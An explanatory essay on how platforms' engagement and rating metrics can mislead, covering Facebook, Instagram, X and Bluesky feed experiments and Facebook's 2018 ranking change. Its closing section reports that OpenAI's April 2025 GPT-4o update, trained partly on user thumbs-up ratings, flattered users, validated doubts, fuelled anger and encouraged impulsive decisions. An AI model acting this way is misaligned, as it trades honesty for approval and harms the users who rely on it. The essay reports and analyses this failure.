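Notifications bring people back to an app, so an A/B test that removes them is likely to show an immediate drop in usage. Facebook's data scientists ran such an experiment for a year. One group received only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. This group used Facebook less at first, but its usage slowly recovered and after a year was higher than that of people who got the normal number. The data scientists attributed this to people returning more often of their own accord when they were disturbed less.

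This account comes from a company post, *Notifications: why less is more*, quoted in the blog entry *Analytics at Meta* (2023). In it, an early loss of usage later became a gain, but the published account has almost no figures. Because it omits the number of users, the sizes of the loss and gain, and a margin of error, outsiders cannot check how strong the result was. Companies also have more reason to publish a story in which being considerate to users helps the business than one in which it doesn't.

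If the account is right, the data scientists saw before the year was up that users were more satisfied, and they kept the experiment running because they expected those users to eventually use Facebook more. In that case, satisfaction predicted the long-run result better than early usage did. A company that can't wait a year might therefore improve a short test by adding a measure such as satisfaction.

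Instagram's daily digest notifications show that a high click rate can also mislead. Meta (2022) reports that software selected the notifications by how likely people were to click, and the click rate rose significantly. But many of the notifications went to very active users who would often have seen the same stories anyway, so clicks were a poor proxy for visits the notifications caused. Dropping those notifications was also risky, since some users may have been active only because they received them, and that dependence takes time to show.

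### Facebook with and without ads

The experiments so far suggest that users react slowly to annoyances. But users may also react very little, however long the experiment runs. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random holdout group of about 0.5 percent of all users free of ads in their newsfeeds. Facebook assigns people to the group when they open an account, so its members have never had ads there.

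Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used the group to measure how much ads reduce Facebook's value to its users. In spring 2022 they asked 53,083 people in 13 countries whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a sum between $5 and $100. A few of those who accepted, chosen at random, got a real offer, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. The median price was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. But people with ads spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook.

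Slides on the study by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues show no sign that ads gradually lowered Facebook's value to users, which should have made the gap in value widest among those who joined longest ago. In the third of users with the longest membership, people with ads valued Facebook at $1.64 a month more than people without them, a difference again within the range of chance. The survey also doesn't seem to have missed users who hated ads and had already left, since median membership was more than 11 years in both groups and differed by only 11 days.

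The result is precise, but the data are still compatible with a meaningful loss, with ads reducing the median value by as much as $3.06 a month. Facebook's average revenue at the time was $3.18 per user per month worldwide, though much higher in North America. Five of the seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research. The experiment compares normal advertising with almost none, so it doesn't show what would happen if Facebook doubled its ads, a limit that Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in an earlier version of the paper.

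The time figures are closer to Pandora's than they first appear. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, who worked on Meta's behalf in an antitrust case, analysed the same holdout in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (2026). They estimated that 1 percent more ads reduces time on Facebook by 0.09 percent. Pandora's long-run figure was 0.07 percent, which was triple the initial response but still small.

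*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar estimate from an experiment that didn't need Facebook's cooperation. The researchers recruited 1,810 American users, who installed a desktop browser extension. For one group, the extension hid most ads, reducing the share of ads in what people saw by 82 percent. Over six weeks, time on Facebook rose by only 6 percent, or about 40 seconds a day. The increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was in two others that gave less weight to extreme users. The effect stayed about the same over 19 weeks.

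The Facebook experiment may have shown no slow build-up because people notice immediately when nearly all the ads disappear, whereas one more ad per hour on the radio is easy to miss. The experiment also lasted nineteen weeks, less than half the time that Pandora's effect took to level off. But a large delayed response is unlikely, since the ad-free users in the nine-year holdout spent only about 10 percent more time on Facebook than other users.

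The same experiment did find a delayed effect when the researchers changed the quality of the ads instead of their number. For another group, the extension replaced each targeted ad with one that Facebook had shown to somebody else. During the first six weeks, people in this group clicked on fewer ads, but the time they spent on Facebook did not change significantly. Over the full 19 weeks, they spent 13 percent less time there than a comparison group, for whom the extension replaced each ad with itself to keep any technical side effects the same. The researchers think people gradually learned that the ads had become less relevant.

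A result can become significant in a longer window without the effect having grown, because the longer window also contains more data. Almost half the participants had also dropped out by then, though at similar rates in every group. Still, the finding is consistent with Google's evidence that people learn from the quality of the ads they see. A six-week test of time spent would have missed the effect, but the fall in ad clicks was visible from the start.

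### Effects outside the comparison

All these experiments compare individuals, so an effect that falls equally on both groups cancels out. If political advertising made a whole country angrier, for example, Facebook users without ads would be exposed to that anger too. Both groups can also buy the same products, at prices that advertising may have raised or lowered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their result as the effect of one person no longer seeing ads, which may differ from the effect of everyone no longer seeing them.

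Even the effect of ads on time spent on the platform can be different at full scale. Suppose ads directly reduce each person's use by 1 percent, and every 1 percent fall in friends' use reduces a person's own use by another 0.5 percent. An ad-free person whose friends all see ads will use the platform about 1 percent more than they do, so a small holdout measures a loss of 1 percent. But when everyone sees ads, each person's loss also reduces their friends' use, and the total loss is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 percent. Goodman and colleagues warn that such network effects may make total demand more sensitive to ads than the holdout results indicate.

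Advertisers and the people who write for a platform create a similar problem. Hohnhold and colleagues note that an experiment that splits users into groups cannot measure how a change affects advertisers or the websites that carry ads, or how they respond. An advertiser who gets fewer clicks from 1 percent of users has little reason to change its campaign. If the same loss affected all users, it might spend its money elsewhere. Writers likewise have little reason to change their work for a holdout group that makes up half a percent of their readers.

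A longer experiment also can't reveal harm to an outcome that nobody recorded. These studies measured clicks, hours, subscriptions, satisfaction and the price people put on access. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent ad may still want $31 to give up Facebook for a month because their family photographs are there. Collis and colleagues list purchases made through ads among the things a full assessment would have to include.

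*Better Feeds* (2025), an expert report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that platforms run holdouts of 12 months or longer at all times, submit them to independent audits and publish the combined results. Twelve months would have been just long enough for most of Pandora's effect to appear. The report also recommends that platforms measure and disclose harm to at-risk groups separately. This is needed because an average over all users can hide serious harm to a few, however long the holdout lasts.

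## Randomized experiments on social media feeds

The advertising experiments mostly recorded what people did, such as clicking, listening or coming back. Social media researchers have also asked people whether they want the posts a ranking system picks for them, to test whether engagement is a good proxy for what users value. Other experiments test for wider social effects, mainly on how people feel about their political opponents, and their results conflict.

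### Asking users about their feeds

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, introduced its ranked feed in 2016. By 2023 the ranking combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In the company's A/B tests, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with a reverse-chronological one, which shows the latest posts from the accounts a user follows.

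For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then answered questions about what they thought of each tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order. Because everyone rated both sets, differences between people could not distort the comparison.

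Participants wanted to see the ranked tweets only slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). For political tweets, they preferred the latest ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed, and 46 percent expressed animosity towards the other political side, compared with 38 percent. Readers felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make people happier, since platforms test whether a ranking brings users back. Happiness rose a little, but anger rose more than twice as much.

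These differences are modest. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. But two weeks of surveys still showed that a feed can hold people's attention with political tweets they would rather not see. A year-long A/B test that measured only time spent would have missed this. Twitter had used a ranked feed for about seven years when the study ran, though the study can't show whether the mismatch existed from the start.

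Stated wishes may also help predict whether people come back. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on actual wants and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Willingness to pay and to return were only stated intentions. In platforms' own long comparisons, users on chronological feeds were less likely to stay. These findings can both be true, because a chronological feed isn't built around people's ideal preferences either.

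Users' stated preferences are also a faulty proxy when the goal is to reduce political hostility. Milli and colleagues scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and built a feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the fall in partisanship and animosity came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

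Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so a platform choosing from all its posts might do better.

Asking people about a single tweet also can't capture everything they want from a feed. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts a feed should prioritize, but they judged the feed as a whole, including its balance of views. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users choose which values their feed should express and how much weight each should get. In experiments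 with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

### Replies and a vocal minority

Engagement can diverge from preference because people react to things they dislike. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for this divergence on X in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used an AI model to label the values in posts from the accounts each person followed. They compared each person's ranking of the values with rankings of the same values by how often they appeared in those posts and by how strongly X's algorithm promoted them. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings were identical, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

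The average correlation was 0.30 for the accounts people followed, so people had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values. It was −0.15 for what the ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication found a similar figure for Democrats but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, so likes and reposts don't explain this. Replies matched people's values much less well, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other action counted as much as a like, replies at that weight would account for about two-thirds of the weighted total. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which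 someone argues with a post, the system treats the argument as interest, and the person sees more posts to argue with.

The study did not change anyone's feed, so it can't show that this loop exists, and the researchers call for an experiment to test it. The evidence on replies is also thin. The researchers had 961 labelled engagement events from 149 people, so if the 6.8 percent refers to those events, it amounts to about 65 replies. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates the data when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because the figures on likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

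X has since changed the weighting, according to its former head of product, Nikita Bier. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes his post saying the company knew that angry replies caused people to see more of the same. The month before, he wrote, X had given predicted replies a 15-fold boost when the post came from a friend, and this cut "ragebait" to about a tenth. He gave no data and didn't say how long the company had known. If the heavy weighting stayed in place from 2023 until then, the correction took about three years.

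Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers could use it to test the effect of engagement ranking directly. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the study, which William Brady led and *Nature* published in 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as the large platforms do, and the second showed the newest posts first. The researchers designed the third to reduce the influence of extreme users, partly by ranking posts from the most prolific users lower.

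Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the same university, gives a lower post-election figure of 57.3 percent for political posts alone. Either way, a test that ended in October would have understated the same ranking's effect in November. The effect grew when events outside the platform changed, and such growth is harder to extrapolate from early data than the slow learning in the advertising experiments.

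Hardly anyone in the study engaged with the toxic or moralized posts. A small group both wrote and responded to them, and the ranking spread them to everyone else. Total engagement can therefore be a poor proxy for what most users want, even if every like is sincere, because most users contribute little to it. After the election, people with the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. But Bluesky's users lean left, so the size of the effect may differ on other platforms.

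### Feeds and hostility between parties

Political scientists use the term affective polarization for dislike of people in the other party. They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on several experiments, including one that replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Removing reshared posts had no effect on polarization either. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another of the experiments, in which the researchers substantially reduced posts from politically like-minded sources. People then saw less uncivil content but did not become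 less polarized.

Later researchers changed people's feeds without a platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American users of X, who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. An AI model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days of normal use, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some people and added extra flagged posts for others, for one week. Two control groups kept their usual feeds.

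The first change cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent, and people then rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group. The second raised exposure by 23 percent, and people rated the other party 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with at least three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility among Americans. The data are compatible with a first effect anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in a survey after the experiment.

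Neither change significantly affected how often people visited X, how long they stayed or how often they liked and shared posts. About three-quarters of users said the extension hadn't affected their experience. A company that ran the same trial and looked only at engagement would have seen no important difference between a feed that made people more hostile and one that made them less hostile.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach for six months, from before the 2024 election until after the January inauguration. It assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Two of the alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal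 to both parties, and a fourth replaced them with ones that contradicted political stereotypes. The fifth added news from reliable outlets.

Averaged over the five feeds, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Polarization as a whole fell by only 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers had specified ten main outcomes in advance. If these were independent and the feeds had no effect, at least one would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold about 40 percent of the time. The estimates for all five feeds pointed in the same direction, which supports the result, although the feeds shared a control group. The result also agrees with what Piccardi and colleagues found. The study detected no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

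Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the added news and the posts that contradicted stereotypes. A feed can therefore reduce hostility while users like it less, so a platform has to decide how to weigh the two.

The remaining large experiment tested X's own ranking. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of them had already been using the chronological feed. When this group switched to the ranked feed, their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on a combined index. For instance, they were 7.4 percentage points less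 likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people identified with.

### What could reconcile the results

| Experiment | Platform | Change to the feed | Length | Main political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological-feed study with Meta, 2020 | Facebook and Instagram | Ranking switched off | Up to 3 months | No detectable effect |
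| Piccardi and colleagues | X | Hostile posts moved down or added | 1 week | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Ranking switched on or off | 7 weeks | More conservative views when switched on; no effect on polarization |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X | Five new rankings | 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

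The length of the experiments explains little of the disagreement between their results. One experiment on X changed feelings within a week, while another had no such effect after seven weeks. The six-month result was no larger than the one-week result. It may be smaller than the table suggests, because the 1.5 degrees include a drop in people's warmth towards their own party, whereas Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party.

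The kind of change made to the feed matters more. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) reports that Piccardi's team regards chronological ranking as a blunt instrument. It changes the whole feed, including sport and family news, but a user who follows angry accounts still sees angry posts. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, political posts made up 46.5 percent of the chronological feed and 50.2 percent of the algorithmic one. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts from people's view. If hostile posts have a modest effect on feelings, their treatment is much more likely to show it.

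Platforms also differ in how much political content they show. In the 2020 study, little of what Facebook users saw was explicitly about politics or news. Among the participants Piccardi and colleagues recruited on X, the share was 32 percent, partly because they screened out people who saw almost none. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the 2020 election, which systematically reduced misinformation in the feed. The chronological feed was therefore being compared with a ranking that showed less misinformation than usual.

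X's ranking may have affected opinions but not feelings about the parties because the researchers measured opinions that change more easily. Views on a war or a criminal investigation can change with the news, while a person's party and dislike of its rivals are often long-standing.

Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation for the results at Meta, based on the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers found that a chronological feed would have shown these users 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than appeared in the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the ranking off doesn't undo those choices, so an experiment that turns it off after years of use can't show what would have happened if the feed had never been ranked.

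The kind of people who had chosen the chronological feed may respond differently to ranking, though adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits didn't remove the asymmetry. Past exposure also can't be the full explanation, since Piccardi and colleagues changed the feelings of people who were already using the ranked feed.

The evidence fits the fairly limited claim that hostile posts make people a little more hostile, but that switching between ordinary ranking and chronological order changes people's exposure to such posts too little for the effect to show. This is weaker evidence of a proxy failure than the user surveys. To show that engagement ranking harms society in this way, an experiment would have to compare what people see under engagement ranking with what they would have seen if nobody had used it.

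### How authors and users adapt

All of these experiments changed what some readers saw but did not change the supply of posts. As with Facebook's small ad-free group, authors had little reason to write differently for so few readers. A change to the whole platform could give authors a reason to change what they write.

Suppose that 10 percent of posts are hostile when every feed is chronological, and that engagement ranking doubles the share readers see, to 20 percent. Users learn that hostile posts do well, and eventually 15 percent of what they write is hostile. A chronological feed is now 15 percent hostile and a ranked one 30 percent. An experiment comparing the two finds a difference of 15 percentage points, although ranking has raised the hostile share of its own feed by 20. The experiment misses 5 points because the hostile share of the chronological feed has also risen by 5. These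 numbers are invented, but Milli and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own study, where the chronological tweets came from users who had posted under engagement ranking for years.

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* reports that posts about the other political side were particularly good at attracting comments and reactions, especially angry ones. This gives people who write posts an incentive to adapt, but it doesn't show that they do.

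The closest experimental evidence comes from a simulated platform. In four studies with 7,295 people, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* tested how ranking affects people's beliefs about what others post. Engagement ranking filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's own side. Participants came to overestimate how normal such posts were, and those who overestimated more also intended to post more of them. The researchers randomized the ranking but not the beliefs, so the evidence that beliefs affect intentions is weaker than the evidence that ranking affects beliefs. Intentions on a simulated platform may also not carry over to real posting. A ranking meant to bridge political divides reduced this content but led people to underestimate how common some of it was.

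In the eight-week Bluesky experiment, people with the engagement feed did not post, like or share significantly differently from the others. They did misjudge how acceptable their network found toxic posts, but the university's two accounts give opposite directions for the error. Kellogg Insight reports that they underestimated their network's tolerance, which fits better with Northwestern's remark that the direction surprised the researchers. Brady thinks this may be because toxic posts often attract criticism. Readers who see the criticism may conclude that such posts are unwelcome, which would discourage imitation.

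Even so, the null result doesn't settle how authors respond. People can learn both from what they read and from how others receive their posts. The experiment changed what participants read, but most of their readers kept their existing feeds, so a participant who wrote something furious would have got about as many likes as before. Eight weeks may also be too short for habits to change, and professional authors such as politicians and journalists, who watch their numbers closely, probably adapt more than ordinary users.

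Stray and colleagues expect these responses to make their alternative feeds more effective at full scale. Less polarized users tend to like and share less polarizing posts, and authors would have more reason to write constructively. This is plausible but not certain, because if a platform rewards posts that software rates as compassionate or personal, some authors will learn to put attacks inside touching stories. The rating would then be a new proxy for authors to exploit, and a trial on readers alone would not detect the problem.

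Measuring how authors respond requires an experiment that changes what they gain from a post. A platform could apply different rankings to whole communities whose members mostly read one another, much as the French job-placement study varied the programme across whole labour markets. This might work for local groups or for languages with few speakers elsewhere. It would not work for a national newspaper or party, which writes for every community and would adapt to the average of the rankings. For those authors, most of the evidence has to come from changes platforms made for everybody, such as Facebook's 2018 decision to give comments and reactions more weight.

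## Company records of Facebook's 2018 ranking change and ChatGPT's 2025 update

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts for all users, which gave publishers and politicians a reason to change what they posted. Leaked internal papers show how the company chose the new formula, what it tested and what its staff later learned. OpenAI has published a similar account of a ChatGPT update that it released in April 2025 and began to withdraw within days. Both changes had done well on the measures the companies relied on.

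### How Facebook chose its formula

During 2017, people commented on, liked and reshared Facebook posts less, and they had been writing fewer posts about their own lives for years. Facebook's staff feared that users would eventually leave. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, publicly gave a different reason for the 2018 ranking change. He said research suggested that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends and family, so Facebook would encourage interaction, even though he expected people to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz found both motives in the company's internal documents in their Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Facebook was therefore using interaction as a proxy for both its users' well-being and their continued activity.

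It called the proxy "meaningful social interactions". Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction with a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment generally counted as significant if it had at least five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's five-word insult therefore added 9 points to a post, 30 times as much as a stranger's like.

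A team put the first version together in just over a month to have it ready by the end of 2017. The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who gave the feedback than about what form it took, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. The team also studied experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post. The weights depended partly on what would keep people posting, which is at best indirect evidence about their well-being. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the team's account doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

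Before the launch, Facebook ran three tests on a subset of users, each with a different strength of the new scoring. Metz doesn't report the results, but tests on a subset of users could hardly have shown how publishers would respond.

### What Facebook's staff found out

The launch was a success by the company's own measures. According to an internal note from November 2019, the new metric had increased revenue, interactions between users and the number of daily users throughout 2018. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments. Time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, though the 2019 note reported that users spent more time looking at the News Feed.

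The effects varied by country. In April 2018 Facebook found that the metric was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it was adding more video to feeds in 11 countries. Its data scientists surveyed users repeatedly over the summer, and many users felt their feeds had got worse.

Publishers complained in the autumn. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official that divisive material was spreading best. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things white people say, which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In November a Facebook researcher checked whether this happened only to BuzzFeed, and found that links with more negative comments also got more clicks for other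 popular publishers. The researcher warned that some publishers would exploit this.

Political parties were already changing their posts to suit the new ranking, according to an internal Facebook report from April 2019. One party's social media team in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 percent negative because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but used what worked. Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

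Facebook's data scientists proposed several repairs, including removing a boost for posts that people were likely to pass on through long chains of reshares. In early tests on civic and health posts, reducing this boost reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When the team asked to extend it, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", the proxy that the repairs were meant to fix. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

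### The angry reaction

The weight on reaction emojis was older than the rest of the formula. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that Facebook made each reaction worth five likes in 2017 because reacting took slightly more effort than liking and signalled stronger feeling. A staff member soon asked whether this would fill the feed with controversial posts, and a colleague replied that it was possible. Zuckerberg publicly suggested that people use the angry reaction to show dislike, although the software would then show them similar posts more often.

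Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that headlines about points for anger were misleading because "love" got the same five points. That is correct, and angry reactions were also rare. According to a 2020 document, people left 429 million a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would have been worth only about 3 percent as much as the likes. Angry reactions mattered because people used them much more often on certain posts, which Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news.

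Facebook cut the value of all reactions to four points in 2018. In 2019 staff proposed lower values for the angry reaction, but the company decided at the last minute not to distinguish between emotions. It cut all reactions to 1.5 points in 2020, and that September, after more than a year of debate, it cut the angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity didn't change by Facebook's own measure.

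Facebook could also halve the ranking score of a post that software judged harmful, but this safeguard failed for posts with extremely high scores. The average post scored a few hundred. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Even after being halved, a score that high was enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

### What the leaked papers can't prove

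The papers are strong evidence of what employees believed and when, and of what executives decided, but weaker evidence that the ranking made politics angrier. Political parties may prefer to blame Facebook for their own attacks, and BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain because its traffic fell by 13 percent in the first half of 2018. The public also saw only the papers that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed, and mostly through journalists' selections.

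Other events coincided with the change. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43 percent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count covers 15 months that began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the new ranking existed. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes an academic study of local party pages in the United States, which found that by the first half of 2019 Republican posts were getting twice as many shares in total as Democratic ones, though Democrats posted more. The researchers thought the ranking might be responsible, and the timing matched what others had seen, but they said it was difficult to know what had caused the shift in late 2018.

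Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. A spokeswoman added that the formula was not a "sea change" because the earlier ranking had also used likes, comments and shares. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that the company had a team to limit the damage.

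These replies answer the broad accusation better than the narrow one. Facebook's own tests of the reshare boost are good evidence that the formula spread false content. The evidence that the formula made authors more negative is mainly what they told Facebook. Their accounts are credible because publishers and parties in several countries described the same incentive, and the analysis of clicks supported them. However, nobody compared these authors with others who still faced the old ranking.

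### The GPT-4o update

By spring 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, most of them through its default model, GPT-4o. The April update was meant to make the model more helpful, but made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The 2025 ChatGPT update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are a reasonable signal, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably added to the problem, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. A system message,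 which gives the model standing instructions, may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the launch of the 2025 update for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations and praised users too much.

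The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says that some testers felt the model was "slightly off" and worried about its tone, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and managers gave the test results more weight than the testers' doubts.

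OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system message to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The update could get good A/B results and still draw public complaints. If one user in a thousand disliked the flattery enough to complain, a test with 10,000 people would produce ten complaints, which would barely affect the average rating. Among 500 million people, half a million would complain, and they could compare examples in public. The flaw was present from the first day of the test, so a longer test with the same measurements might only have strengthened the case for launching.

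Restoring the previous version didn't remove the sycophancy either. That model dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because an older one would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5, a less flattering model, the default. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o still scored highest for sycophancy among OpenAI's models when it was removed from ChatGPT in February 2026.

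### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it added more specific commitments:

- to test for sycophancy before launches, and improve its offline and A/B tests generally
- to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the A/B results are good
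- to give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes add an early trial for volunteers
- to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations

The new tests are the easiest part to verify. For GPT-5, OpenAI measured sycophancy on fixed prompts and in early A/B tests, where it was 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. The live tests therefore measured sycophancy directly, not only whether people liked the answers. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a GPT-5 update developed with more than 170 mental health experts gave 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of its standards. According to The Decoder, compliance with the company's standards on emotional dependency rose from 50 to 97 percent.

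Before releasing GPT-5.4 in 2026, OpenAI tried a method closer to real use. It took anonymized conversations between users and an older model, had the new model write its own version of the last reply, and used software to label the results. This covers topics that a test designer might not think of. But the earlier replies still come from the older model, so the method can't show how the conversation would have gone if the new model had written every reply.

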